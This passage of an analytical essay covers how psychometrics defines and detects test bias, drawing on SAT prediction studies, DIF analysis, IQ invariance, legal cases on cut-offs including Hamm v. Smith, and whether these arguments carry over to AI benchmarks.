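For example, suppose two groups have average abilities of 100 and 90, and 90 per cent of the variation in scores within each group reflects ability and the rest reflects luck. People who score 110 have on average been a little lucky, so the best estimate of their ability is a tenth of the way back towards their own group's average. That is 109 for a member of the first group and 108 for a member of the second. A single prediction for everyone who scores 110 will therefore slightly overestimate the ability of those in the lower-scoring group, even though the test measures everyone in the same way.

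A test maker could remove this over-prediction by adding questions that are unfairly hard for the lower-scoring group. The prediction lines would then match, and the test would pass Cleary's check because it had become biased. Borsboom and colleagues reasonably take this as an argument against her definition. The result also depends on whether the researcher compares the college performance of people with the same test result or the test results of people with the same college performance. In the table above, people who pass do worse at college if they come from group A, which looks like bias in A's favour. With other data, group A might show this pattern and also have lower test scores than equally successful people from the other group, which looks like bias against A.

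Measurement invariance does not guarantee Cole's kind of fairness either. Borsboom and colleagues show that if two groups' abilities are equally spread out, a single cut-off on an invariant test will miss a larger share of the qualified people in the lower-scoring group, because more of them are only just qualified and can fail by chance. The only remedy is a separate cut-off for each group, but then two people with the same score can get different decisions.

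### Searching for biased questions

Researchers can also look for bias one item at a time. An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if it is harder for members of one group than for equally able members of another. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, distinguish DIF from "impact", a simple difference in the share of each group that gets the item right. If one group has studied more algebra, an algebra item will show impact but need not show DIF.

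ETS looks for DIF with the Mantel-Haenszel procedure. The analyst sorts test-takers by total score and compares the groups only within each score level. Suppose 100 people from each group scored 30, and 60 in the first group but only 40 in the second answered an item correctly. The odds of a correct answer are 60/40 = 1.5 in the first group and 40/60 = 0.67 in the second, so the odds ratio is 2.25. The procedure makes the same comparison at every score level and combines the results into one ratio.

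Suppose the combined ratio is also 2.25. ETS then multiplies its natural logarithm by −2.35, which gives a "delta" of about −1.9. The minus sign means that the item is harder for the group under study. *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!* lists the ETS categories and puts the threshold for "moderate to large" DIF at 1.5 delta units, or 0.64 on the logarithmic scale. The result must also be clearly above 1 delta after allowing for chance. With 200 people, the estimate for this item would be too uncertain to meet that condition, but 1,000 people would be enough.

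An item with large DIF may have little effect on a total score. This one lowers the second group's average score by 0.2 marks, so five such items would lower it by one mark. DIF also does not prove that the item is unfair. If a mathematics question is harder for one group because it is about baseball, the setters should replace baseball with another topic. But if it is harder because that group's schools did not teach fractions, which the test is supposed to cover, the setters have a reason to keep it.

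The larger difficulty is finding people of "equal ability", because analysts usually match them by total score on the test they are checking. In the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on ability minus difficulty. If every item is 0.5 units harder for one group, its members are expected to score the same as members of the other group whose ability is 0.5 units lower. Matching by total score then pairs them with less able people, and no item stands out. If 39 of 40 items had this fault, the fair one would look biased in the group's favour.

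If a few items are bad, it helps to remove the suspicious ones from the total and match people again. But *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* describes a simulation in which false alarms tended to become more common as the number of biased items grew. Only evidence from outside the test can reveal a bias that runs evenly through all of it.

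### The SAT and college grades

Cleary compared Black and white students at three integrated colleges. Most of the colleges had no record of students' race, so at one, two people judged race from identification photographs and checked their judgements against a list from the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. She found no significant difference between the groups' prediction lines at the two eastern colleges, but at the third, in the southwest, the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. She did not think three colleges were enough to support a general conclusion.

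*Test Bias* (Temp, 1971) extended the comparison to 13 colleges and looked in particular for predictions lower than the grades Black students earned. By the time Cole wrote, studies by Cleary, Temp and others suggested that such under-prediction was very rare.

Far larger studies have since found over-prediction. *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2019) used the records of 223,858 students at 171 colleges. The table gives the average difference between students' actual first-year grades and the grades each measure predicted, on a scale where the top grade is 4. A minus sign means over-prediction.

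| | SAT | School grades | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black students | −0.13 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Hispanic students | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| White students | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Women | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| Men | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| No parent finished high school | −0.04 | −0.15 | −0.04 |

By Cleary's definition, women are the large group with the strongest case that the SAT is biased against them, because it under-predicts their college grades. The SAT over-predicts Black students' college grades, and high school grades over-predict them by more. Marini and colleagues call these errors minor, and most are small compared with the ordinary spread of grades, which is 0.81. They wrote the study for the College Board, which owns the SAT, so readers may want to compare it with independent research.

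In *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing*, Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce re-analysed earlier College Board data from 176 colleges. At average test scores and school grades, Black students' college grades were 0.19 points below white students', which agrees fairly well with the other study. But the gap varied between colleges by more than chance and differences between the student bodies could explain. In many samples, the groups' predicted grades differed by as much as 0.25 points, in either direction. An admissions office that relies on the national average may therefore be wrong about its own students.

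Luck on the test, as in the example of the two people who scored 110, can explain only a little of the over-prediction. In the 2019 study, black students averaged 60 points below white students on the reading and writing section. If about 9 per cent of the variation in those scores is random, then without luck, black and white students with the same score would differ by roughly 5 points on average, compared with a standard deviation of 83. Aguinis and colleagues list other possible causes, including teachers who mark one group more leniently, differences in mentoring, and courses of unequal difficulty.

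The courses students choose also affect how well the SAT appears to predict grades within each group. In the 2019 study, the correlation between SAT scores and grades was 0.44 for Black students and 0.50 for white students. *Effects of range restriction and criterion contamination on differential validity* (2018) corrected for course choice and for colleges having grades only for the students they admit. With these corrections, the difference between the correlations for Black and white students was no longer significant for first-year grades, but a difference remained for four-year grades. Paul Sackett, who co-wrote the paper, had been a consultant to the College Board.

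### Freedle's easy and hard questions

In 2003 Roy Freedle, who had worked at ETS, compared Black and white students with equal total SAT scores. He found that white students tended to do better on easy verbal items, while Black students tended to do better on hard ones. He suggested that easy items use everyday words, which can mean different things in different communities, while hard items use words that people learn mainly from school and books. He proposed giving Black students a second score based only on the harder half of the test. He estimated that this would raise some students' scores by 200 to 300 points and cut the average gap between Black and white students by a third.

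As Dorans (2010) explains in *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?*, Freedle's calculation had a serious fault because it left out people who had not answered an item. Suppose half a group runs out of time before a late question, and 80 per cent of the rest get it right. The group's success rate is 40 per cent, but Freedle's method gives 80. When Dorans, who worked at ETS, corrected the calculation, most of the benefit of the second score disappeared.

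Santelices and Wilson, in *Unfair Treatment?*, retested the claim with newer data from California and some of the critics' corrections. They still found the pattern, but it was less prevalent than Freedle had reported. The result was unstable. For one set of items, the correlation between DIF and the share of people who answered correctly was −0.41 in one sample and −0.14 in another. A negative figure means harder items favoured Black students. Dorans then used national data for the same items, from 227,931 white and 28,753 Black test-takers, and got −0.18.

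Dorans never denied that the correlation exists, only that it shows bias. Other critics suggested that guessing causes it, because even able students often guess on very hard questions, and everyone guesses about equally well. ETS's own analysis of six editions of the test from 1999 classified 452 of 468 verbal items as having negligible DIF. Only one item was in the worst category, and it favoured Black students. These figures are good evidence that ETS had removed individual biased questions, but weaker evidence against a bias common to all the questions, because the analysis matched people by total score, which such a bias would also affect.

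In *The Revised SAT Score and Its Potential Benefits* (2015), Santelices and Wilson calculated the hard-question score Freedle had proposed as a remedy, using students from California's public schools. Compared with the ordinary SAT, the score did not significantly improve minority students' chances of admission, predict college results better or reduce over-prediction.

### IQ across groups and generations

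Researchers have studied measurement invariance more directly in IQ tests. An IQ test has several parts, which depend on the underlying abilities to different degrees. If two groups differ only in those abilities, the gap between their average scores should be larger on the parts that depend more on those abilities. If the gap on one part is much larger or smaller than expected, that part is probably measuring something else in one of the groups.

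Conor Dolan applied this check in 2000 to Black and white American children's scores on a Wechsler test and found that invariance held reasonably well. Several accounts of the score gap fitted the data about equally, so he could not tell whether it was mainly a gap in *g*. In 2010 Jelte Wicherts and Dolan re-analysed the scores of ethnic minority children on a Dutch test. Earlier researchers had thought these scores nearly free of bias, but Wicherts and Dolan found severe bias. A result for one test and one pair of groups therefore cannot be assumed to hold for others.

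Even when invariance holds, it doesn't show what caused a gap between groups. A perfectly invariant reading test would still show a gap between children who went to school and children who did not. Anne Anastasi, a leading author on testing, wrote in 1961 that a comparison of groups can answer only one question directly: "How do these groups differ under existing cultural conditions?" Invariance tests, like DIF analysis, also cannot detect a bias that lowers every part of the test in proportion to how much that part depends on ability, because its effect looks exactly like lower ability.

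Invariance fails most clearly between generations, in the long rise in test performance that Flynn documented, called the Flynn effect. Flynn found that between 1947 and 2002 American children gained about 24 points on Similarities, a part of the Wechsler test that asks what two things have in common, but only about 2 points on arithmetic. Both parts are good measures of *g* within one generation. If people had simply become more intelligent, scores on every part of the test should have risen roughly in line with how much that part depends on *g*.

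He attributed the gains to people learning to think in categories. A child today who is asked what dogs and rabbits have in common says that both are mammals, which earns full marks. A child in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. In 2004, Wicherts and colleagues ran formal invariance tests on five sets of data from different generations and found that higher underlying ability alone could not account for the gains. The same score on the same test can therefore mean different things in 1950 and 2000.

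Wicherts and colleagues noted that invariance had held much better between Black and white Americans than between generations, so test bias between generations does not imply that today's gaps between ethnic groups also come from a biased test. The Flynn effect does show that changes in surroundings can move a population's average by 15 points or more in about fifty years, because genes cannot have changed nearly so fast.

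### Stereotype threat

The situation in which people take a test could also bias it. *Stereotype threat* is the idea that people do worse when they fear confirming a low opinion of their group. In a 1995 experiment, Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson gave Stanford students difficult verbal questions. Black students did worse than white students with similar SAT scores when the researchers described the questions as a test of ability, but the two groups did about equally well when the questions were described as a problem-solving exercise.

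If this happens in real examinations, equally able people get different scores because of their group, which breaks measurement invariance. The effect might lower performance on every question, so a DIF analysis could miss it.

Textbooks often reported that Steele and Aronson's experiment had made the score gap between Black and white students disappear. Sackett and two colleagues pointed out in 2004 that Steele and Aronson had adjusted the results for students' SAT scores. The experiment had removed only an extra gap beyond the one already present in those SAT scores.

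Later studies of stereotype threat have mostly found smaller effects, or none. A 2019 meta-analysis by Oren Shewach, Sackett and Sander Quint covered 45 samples tested under conditions that could occur in a real exam. The threat lowered scores by 0.14 standard deviations on average, and there were signs that researchers had left some null results unpublished. In 2018 Paulette Flore and colleagues reported a preregistered experiment with 2,064 Dutch secondary-school students. Reminding girls of the stereotype about women and mathematics did not lower their scores.

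Defenders of the theory can answer that a real exam may be threatening even without a reminder of the stereotype, so an experiment that adds one would underestimate the effect. The Dutch study also provides little evidence about race. Still, stereotype threat probably explains only a small part of the gaps in admissions test scores.

### Compared with what?

Defenders of these tests usually argue that they predict about as well for one group as for another. The American Psychological Association's task force concluded in 1996 that, as predictors of future performance, intelligence tests did not seem to be biased against Black Americans. Employers' tests tend to over-predict the job performance of lower-scoring minorities, and the SAT tends to over-predict their college grades. Defenders add that a college without a test still has to select students by other means, which may be worse. School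 grades over-predict college grades by more than the SAT does for Black students and for students whose parents did not finish high school.

Recent research has strengthened this argument for the most selective American colleges, many of which stopped requiring tests during the pandemic. In 2024 John Friedman, Bruce Sacerdote and Michele Tine reported that students with the top SAT score of 1600 earned first-year college grades 0.43 points higher than students with 1200, after allowing for differences in background. High school grades predicted much less. Students with the same test score did about equally well whether they came from richer or poorer families. Dartmouth College brought its test requirement back after researchers there found that some disadvantaged applicants had withheld scores that would have helped them get in.

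The case is weaker elsewhere. Santelices and Wilson's 2015 paper cites a study of the University of California by Saul Geiser and Roger Studley. In that study, applicants' school grades and their results on separate tests of school subjects together predicted 21.0 per cent of the variation in college grades. Adding the main SAT raised this to 21.1 per cent. That result counts against the main SAT more than against standardised testing in general, because the subject tests were also standardised.

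All these comparisons assume that college grades or job ratings measure success accurately. Thorndike complained in 1971 that the debate assumed a "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased" measure of success. Suppose a test underrates every member of a group by 50 points, and a 50-point difference in scores normally goes with a 0.2 difference in college grades. If lecturers also mark the group down by 0.2, the same prediction line fits everyone and Cleary's check finds no bias. If they mark it down by 0.4, the test appears to favour the group. Hutchinson and Mitchell raise this possibility for the SAT, which may be biased "but less so than the GPA", the grade average researchers use to judge it.

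Given this objection, the prediction studies cannot completely rule out bias in the tests. Showing that lecturers are in fact biased would require separate evidence, such as whether marks change when lecturers do not know whose work they are reading. For jobs, researchers could count errors or finished repairs instead of relying on a supervisor's opinion. These counts depend less on anyone's opinion of a group, but they still depend on who got the better training and the easier work.

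## What changes when a test score becomes a cut-off?

An admissions officer who reads whole applications can treat SAT scores of 1190 and 1200 as practically equal. If the college sets a minimum of 1200, the applicant with 1190 is rejected and the one with 1200 is still considered, while a score of 1500 no longer gives any advantage over 1200. A cut-off can therefore turn a modest gap in scores between groups into a large gap in their pass rates. It also lets small measurement errors decide whether people near the cut-off pass.

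### How a cut-off magnifies a gap

Suppose two groups' scores follow the normal curve with the same spread, and their averages differ by half a standard deviation (7.5 points on an IQ scale). The table shows the share of each group that passes, with the cut-off measured from the higher-scoring group's average.

| Cut-off | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below | 84.1% | 69.1% | 1.2 |
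| At the average | 50.0% | 30.9% | 1.6 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 15.9% | 6.7% | 2.4 |
| 2 standard deviations above | 2.3% | 0.6% | 3.7 |

The gap between the averages is the same in every row. The ratio grows because the normal curve thins out faster and faster towards its ends, so the same shift removes a larger share of the people who are left. Similarly, the ratio between the groups' failure rates grows as the cut-off falls. At the lowest cut-off in the table, 15.9 per cent of one group and 30.9 per cent of the other fail.

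As the cut-off rises, the gap between the groups grows when measured as a ratio but shrinks in percentage points, from 19 at the average to less than 2 at the highest cut-off. The ratio is more useful for understanding why one group holds so few of the top posts, and the difference in percentage points for counting how many people lose a place.

Two groups with the same average score can have different pass rates. If one group's scores are 10 per cent more spread out, 3.5 per cent of that group pass the highest cut-off, compared with 2.3 per cent of the other.

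The gap between the groups has the same effect on pass rates whether it comes from a real difference in skill or a fault in the test. But if a fault caused the whole half-deviation gap, the lower-scoring group would wrongly lose 58 per cent of its places at a cut-off one standard deviation above the higher-scoring group's mean, and 73 per cent at two.

### Errors near the line

If someone could take a test repeatedly without learning from it, their scores would still vary. Psychologists call the long-run average the person's *true score*, and the typical distance of a single score from that average the *standard error of measurement*. On an IQ test this error is often about 3 points. If someone scores 72, a psychologist can then be about 68 per cent confident that the true score is between 69 and 75, and about 95 per cent confident that it is between 66 and 78.

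With a cut-off of 70, a person whose true score is 68 will score above it about a quarter of the time, while a person whose true score is 60 will do so about once in 2,300 tests. The test is equally precise for both people, but only the one near the cut-off faces much risk of a wrong decision.

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. A cut-off of 75 would miss very few people with true scores of 70 or less, but the share of the population below the cut-off would rise from 2.3 to 4.8 per cent. Most of the people added would have true scores above 70.

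### Job tests and separate scoring

Until 1965 the Duke Power Company employed Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina only in the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other operating departments. On 2 July 1965, the day the employment part of the Civil Rights Act took effect, the company began to require new employees who wanted to work outside the labour department to get satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests. It also required a high school diploma. That September it let existing employees without diplomas transfer to better jobs if they passed a general intelligence test and a test of mechanical comprehension.

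In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), Chief Justice Warren Burger noted that the company had set its cut-offs on two tests near the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have excluded about half of all graduates. In another case, 58 per cent of white test-takers but only 6 per cent of Black test-takers had passed a battery that included the same two tests.

Duke Power had never studied whether its tests predicted job performance. White employees hired before the company required a diploma had continued to perform satisfactorily and win promotions. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, whatever an employer intends, it may not use a test that disproportionately excludes Black workers unless the test is related to job performance. Chief Justice Burger wrote that a test must measure whether a person suits a particular job, not just judge the person "in the abstract". The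 ruling did not require equal pass rates, and employers could keep any test they could show was related to job performance.

In 1978 federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that a test might need such a justification if any group's pass rate was less than four-fifths of the highest group's. The test in the table above satisfies this rule only at the lowest cut-off, where the lower-scoring group's pass rate is 82 per cent of the other's. An employer could therefore change whether a test satisfies the rule by moving the cut-off, without changing any questions.

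Another way to remove the disparity is to rank applicants only within their own group. During the 1980s the US Employment Service, which refers job-seekers to employers, did this in many states with its General Aptitude Test Battery. It gave employers each applicant's percentile rank within one of three groups (Black, Hispanic or other). If two groups' averages differ by half a standard deviation, a score equal to the higher average is at the 50th percentile in the higher-scoring group and the 69th in the other.

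The Justice Department objected in 1986 that adjusting scores in this way discriminated against white applicants. A National Research Council committee studied the practice and in 1989 recommended that score adjustments continue. It reasoned that the test predicted job performance only modestly, so a common cut-off would turn away a larger share of the capable workers in the lower-scoring groups. Cole had described the same unfairness in college admissions. Opponents replied that two people who give the same answers should get the same score. Cleary's definition of bias supports their view, because employers' tests already tend to over-predict the performance of lower-scoring minorities.

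Congress sided with the opponents in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Act also wrote the *Griggs* principle into statute, as *The Roots of Disparate Impact* explains. An employer whose test produces unequal pass rates may have to justify the test, but cannot even out the rates by scoring the groups separately. The employer can still choose another test or move the cut-off for everyone. Age is not on the list, so the ban does not affect the age norms of IQ tests.

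### IQ tests and special classes in California

In the 1970s Black children made up about 10 per cent of California's pupils but 25 per cent of those in classes for the "educable mentally retarded", the official term at the time. The classes taught social adjustment and simple job skills instead of the normal curriculum. In Riverside, fewer than one child in five ever returned to a regular classroom. In a lawsuit brought by Black families, Judge Peckham ruled that the state could no longer use IQ tests to place Black children in these classes without the court's approval (*Larry P. v. Riles*, 1979).

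Lowering the cut-off probably spared thousands of children of all races a place in these classes without making the classes less disproportionate. Until 1970 school districts used maximum IQs of between 75 and 85, and then the legislature lowered the limit to about 70. Black children scored about one standard deviation below white children on average, and Peckham cited testimony that about 2 per cent of all children fell below the new limit, compared with 15 per cent of Black children. Enrolment dropped from 57,148 in 1968–69 to 19,289 in 1976–77, but the Black share of the classes stayed at about 25 per cent.

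California law also required psychologists to consider a child's background and everyday behaviour, but schools paid more attention to the IQ score. A former director of special education in Berkeley testified that there was "a magic" about the number. When state investigators sampled 47 files in San Francisco, they found an IQ score in 46, a developmental history in 35 and a request for information about everyday behaviour in 23.

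Peckham called the tests biased partly because he believed an unbiased test of ability should produce the same pattern of scores in different groups. This is the equal-averages definition, which is a poor guide to bias. He argued more convincingly that nobody had validated the tests for this use. Even a test that predicts school grades well may be poor evidence that a child of eight should leave the normal curriculum for good. He added that he was not making a final judgement on the scientific validity of intelligence tests. In 1980 a federal judge in Chicago examined each question in similar tests, found only a handful that he thought biased, and allowed schools to keep using the tests.

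The imbalance also had causes other than the IQ tests. California suspended the tests for these placements in 1975. In 20 districts with 80 per cent of the state's Black pupils, the Black share of new placements then fell only from 50 to 46 per cent. Peckham accepted that this drop was consistent with the tests having contributed to the imbalance but did not prove that they had.

An appeal court upheld the ban by two votes to one in 1984 (Foster, 1984). Two years later, Peckham extended it to all special education referrals of Black children. Some Black parents who wanted their children to take IQ tests challenged the extension. Peckham withdrew it in 1992 because he had not adequately considered the interests of such families, and the appeal court agreed with the withdrawal (Education Week, 1994). The original ban remains in force, according to *Special Education Assessment of African American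 Students* (Calomese, 2022), a memorandum from the state's education department. The classes no longer exist under that name, and no court has decided which present-day placements are equivalent. The state has also never used the procedure for getting a test approved.

### Five scores and a line at 70

An IQ cut-off can also help determine whether a state may execute someone. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disabilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled*, the Court reasoned that their disability makes them less blameworthy and less able to control themselves, which weakens the case for the death penalty as retribution or as a deterrent. The Court left states to define intellectual disability. Alabama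 requires a defendant to prove an IQ of 70 or below and substantial deficits in everyday skills, both beginning before age 18.

The Court then held, in *Hall v. Florida* (2014), that states must take a test's standard error of measurement into account. Florida had refused to consider other evidence of disability from a man with seven valid scores between 71 and 80. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), a man had a score of 74, with a range of 69 to 79. Texas judges had discounted the lower part of the range because he had probably been depressed and made little effort on the test. The Court held that such personal details could not narrow the range.

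Neither decision explained how to combine several scores, and that became the question in the Supreme Court of the United States' *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). In 1997 Joseph Smith and an accomplice robbed a man called Durk Van Dam and beat him to death. An Alabama court sentenced Smith to death. He has taken five IQ tests:

| Test | Score | Error range |
|---|---|---|
| At school | 75 | – |
| At school | 74 | – |
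| For his sentencing in 1998 | 72 | 69 to 75 |
| By an expert for Smith | 78 | 72 to 83 (95% confidence) |
| By an expert for Alabama | 74 | 70 to 79 (95% confidence) |

The confidence level can determine which side of the cut-off a single score falls on. The last score of 74 has a range of 71 to 78 at 90 per cent confidence, which excludes the cut-off of 70, but at 95 per cent the range reaches it. *Hall* did not specify a confidence level.

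The choice of a rule for combining the scores matters even more:

| Rule | Result | 70 or below? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 78 | No |
| Mean | 74.6 | No |
| Median | 74 | No |
| Statistical composite, if the tests correlate 0.9 | 73.5 | No |
| Lowest score | 72 | No |
| Lower end of the lowest score's range | 69 | Yes |

Smith's five scores are within six points of one another, so the tests agree quite well. But he meets Alabama's IQ requirement under one rule for combining the scores and fails it under the others. The choice of rule matters at least as much for him as which test he took.

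The composite is lower than the mean because few people do equally badly on every test. Averages of five scores are therefore less spread out across the population than single scores. If each pair of tests correlates 0.9, the averages have a standard deviation of about 14.4 instead of 15. About 4.5 per cent of people would score below 74.6 on a single test, but only 3.9 per cent would average less than that over five. To put such an average back on the usual IQ scale, a psychologist has to move it slightly further from 100. Smith's scores are 25, 26, 28, 22 and 26 points below 100, a total of 127, so

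composite = 100 − 127 / √(5 + 20 × 0.9) = 100 − 127 / √23 ≈ 73.5

Under the square root, 5 is the number of tests and 20 is the number of pairs, counting each pair twice. No expert in the case calculated a composite. The correlation of 0.9 is an assumption, and the composite would fall to 70 if the correlation were about 0.65, but the main IQ tests usually correlate more strongly than that.

### Why the Supreme Court did not choose

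The federal trial judge called Smith's case close and decided that the scores did not settle it. After considering Smith's schooling and daily life, the judge found in 2021 that Smith was intellectually disabled. The appeal court agreed in 2023, apparently because the error range of his lowest score extended down to 69. When the Supreme Court asked for clarification, the appeal court said it had considered all the scores "holistically", together with the expert testimony.

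The Supreme Court agreed in 2025 to decide how courts should treat multiple scores, but on 21 May 2026 it dismissed the case by five votes to four without choosing a method. The ruling in Smith's favour therefore stands. The Court did not explain the dismissal, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave her own reasons in an opinion joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson.

Sotomayor pointed out that even Alabama did not want one compulsory formula. It told the Court that judges could use the median, the average, a composite, the overlap between the ranges or only the highest score. Yet Alabama had not asked the trial judge to use any of these methods, and none of the experts, including its own, had combined the scores this way. She knew of no state legislature, state court or federal appeal court that required judges to do it. She thought the Court was in no position to choose between the methods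 without evidence about them.

She also defended the trial judge's approach. Although the men in *Hall* and *Moore* had several valid scores above 70 and none below, the Court had required judges to consider evidence about their daily lives. Under professional guidance, psychologists should likewise interpret a set of scores with clinical judgement and not diagnose from IQ alone.

Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that *Atkins* had replaced case-by-case decisions with a rule for a whole category of people, which needs a clear boundary. He read *Hall* as allowing a cut-off of 70 as long as courts considered measurement error. On that reading, Smith had to prove that his IQ was 70 or below, and the lower courts had found only that it could be. Alito would have sent the case back for them to use any sound method, such as a composite, the median (if the scores' ranges overlap) or possibly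 an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster.

He was right that the lower end of the range around the lowest score is a bad estimate. He imagined a pupil with eleven scores between the 80s and 100 and a single score of 71, whose range would extend down to 68. A rule based on the lowest score would ignore the other eleven. The rule also becomes easier to satisfy with every extra test. If a man's true score is 76, the standard error is 3, and the errors are independent, the range around a single score has a 16 per cent chance of reaching 70. Over five tests, the chance that at least one range reaches 70 is 58 per cent.

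Alabama's suggestion to use only the highest score has the opposite fault. A man with a true score of 68 who took five tests would have a 77 per cent chance of scoring above 70 at least once, and the state could execute him on the basis of that score.

The two justices disagreed most about what the line at 70 is for. Alito treated an IQ of 70 or below as part of the definition of the protected group. He accused the lower courts of lowering their estimate of Smith's IQ because he had no bank account and found it hard to buy groceries, although *Moore* forbids using personal details this way. Sotomayor saw IQ as evidence of a condition that the number cannot fully measure. She thought the trial judge had not changed the error ranges and had used Smith's daily life as further evidence of how well his mind worked.

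Alito objected that Sotomayor's approach turns a trial into a battle of experts. The lower courts had admitted that Smith's case largely depended on which expert the judge believed. Sotomayor replied that Alito's approach has the same problem, since he was willing to let an expert make a judgement call about where the scores cluster.

### Is the true score higher or lower?

Alito argued that Smith's higher scores were probably more accurate than his lower ones, because tiredness, anxiety or deliberate failure can lower a score and nothing comparable raises it. But Sotomayor quoted the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, which had told the Court that when several scores are far below 100, the true score is likely to be even lower. The association called this regression to the mean.

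Neither argument is convincing as it stands. Alito defined a true IQ as the average of a long run of tests. By that definition, the errors above and below it balance out, so high scores are not generally more accurate than low ones. His argument would work better if "true" meant what a person can do on a good day, but in his own account of error ranges he assumes that scores fall evenly on both sides of the true one. Scores can also be too high because of lucky guesses, practice on earlier tests or outdated norms.

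Regression to the mean normally implies the opposite of what the association claims. Someone who scores 72 is more likely to have had bad luck than good, so with a standard error of 3 the best estimate of the true score is about 73. The association may have meant the effect that makes a composite lower than the mean. That effect is real, but with correlations of 0.9 it lowers Smith's result by only about one point.

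Even a court that used a composite score, as Alito advised, might not get a clear answer. He would let the court reject a claim if the composite's error range stayed above 70. If each test has an independent error of 3 points, the 95 per cent range for Smith runs from about 71 to 76, and he loses. If the psychologist also treats everything else that makes the tests disagree as error, the range runs from about 69 to 78, and the court has to look at other evidence. The choice between these ranges depends on whether different IQ tests measure exactly the same thing, and the court can't tell that from Smith's five scores.

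For now, each state can decide how to treat multiple scores, within the limits set by *Hall* and *Moore*. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Intellectual Disability, Geography, and a Life-or-Death Decision* warns that a defendant's life could therefore depend on where the trial takes place. Alito's opinion would have ruled out some bad methods but not this risk, because he too would have let states and courts choose among several others.

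## Does the comparison between IQ tests and AI benchmarks hold?

Alito and Sotomayor had the same five scores but disagreed about the purpose of the cutoff at 70. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that purposes and values enter every test of intelligence, whether people or machines take it. In their view, calling something intelligent praises it as well as describing it, so nobody can decide what counts as intelligent without deciding which abilities are worth having. Values therefore affect which tasks go into an IQ test and what its makers accept as evidence that it works. Once schools and employers use the test, it also changes the people it measures. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li conclude that all of this applies to AI benchmarks too, so no benchmark is free of values.

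The conclusion is correct, but it implies less about any particular benchmark than it seems to, and some steps in the argument are weaker than others.

### Praise and description

Philosophers call a concept *thick* if it both evaluates and describes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of Max calling Jane courageous, which expresses approval and also describes her as willing to face risk. "Good" is a thin concept, because calling Jane good expresses approval but describes little about her. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li take their view that intelligence is thick from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's *Situated Knowledge and the Interplay of Value Judgments and Evidence* (2002). They think cultures and experts disagree about what intelligence includes because they value different abilities.

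It is less clear that the praise is part of the word's meaning. In *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Vayrynen (2016) treats this as an open question about thick words in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts*, many philosophers think a thick word can express praise in one context and not in another. A detective who calls a burglar intelligent is probably warning colleagues, not praising the burglar. If the praise is optional, a psychologist could use "intelligence" as a neutral label for some set of abilities.

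The argument about tasks does not really need thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once, because someone has to choose which abilities to test even when the names of those abilities are neutral. "Object recognition" is a neutral term, but somebody had to decide that naming the object in a photograph was the part of vision most worth testing. Thick concepts matter more for safety benchmarks. Two people who agree on every fact about an insult can still disagree about whether it is "toxic", while people hardly ever disagree in this way about the answer to a sum.

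### Can a statistical definition avoid the choice?

The psychologists Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham found *g* in data from 31 non-Western countries. They propose that researchers study *g* instead of "intelligence". They say the boundaries of *g* are a matter of "statistical observation" and do not depend on culture.

This reply is stronger than Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li acknowledge, because *g* hardly changes from one broad test battery to another. But the statistics cannot show that the usual kinds of mental task are the right ones, or that a school or employer should select people by *g*.

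*Unsocial Intelligence*, a later paper by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), considers a more modest version, in which *g* is only shorthand for the correlations between tests and does not explain anything. It compares this version with attempts to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human abilities across the board. One of these, *Levels of AGI*, aimed to provide a common language for comparing models, but it left out physical tasks without explaining why and called for tasks that people value for more than economic reasons. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI by "most economically valuable work". Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing whether a machine could walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. That ability would get no credit under *Levels of AGI* but might get some under OpenAI's definition.

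### Choosing the question without choosing the answer

Defenders of value-free science say that values may decide what a test measures but need not affect the result, just as a geologist may look for oil because she wants to be rich, but her motive doesn't affect where the oil is. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li largely accept this. They write that once researchers have settled the tasks and the standards of validity, only considerations of truth should decide what the results show.

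So a value-laden benchmark can still give a correct answer to the question its makers chose. In *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, Anderson argues that values are used illegitimately when they drive the research towards a conclusion fixed in advance. By this test, a company can legitimately build a benchmark of legal questions because it sells software to lawyers, as long as its own model could do badly. If the company deletes the questions its model gets wrong, the good score is worthless. Similarly, Terman and Merrill dropped tasks with large sex differences from their IQ test, so the similar averages of boys and girls on it are poor evidence that the sexes are equally intelligent.

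Choosing what a test should predict works in much the same way. Arthur Jensen defended IQ tests by arguing that they improve predictions in "a larger, more important sphere of activity". People have to decide which spheres are important, but whether a test predicts success in them is a question of fact. Benchmark makers often neither choose the spheres nor check the predictions. The usual check in machine learning is to test a model on examples held back from the dataset it learned from, which reveals little about anything outside that dataset.

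### How much evidence is enough?

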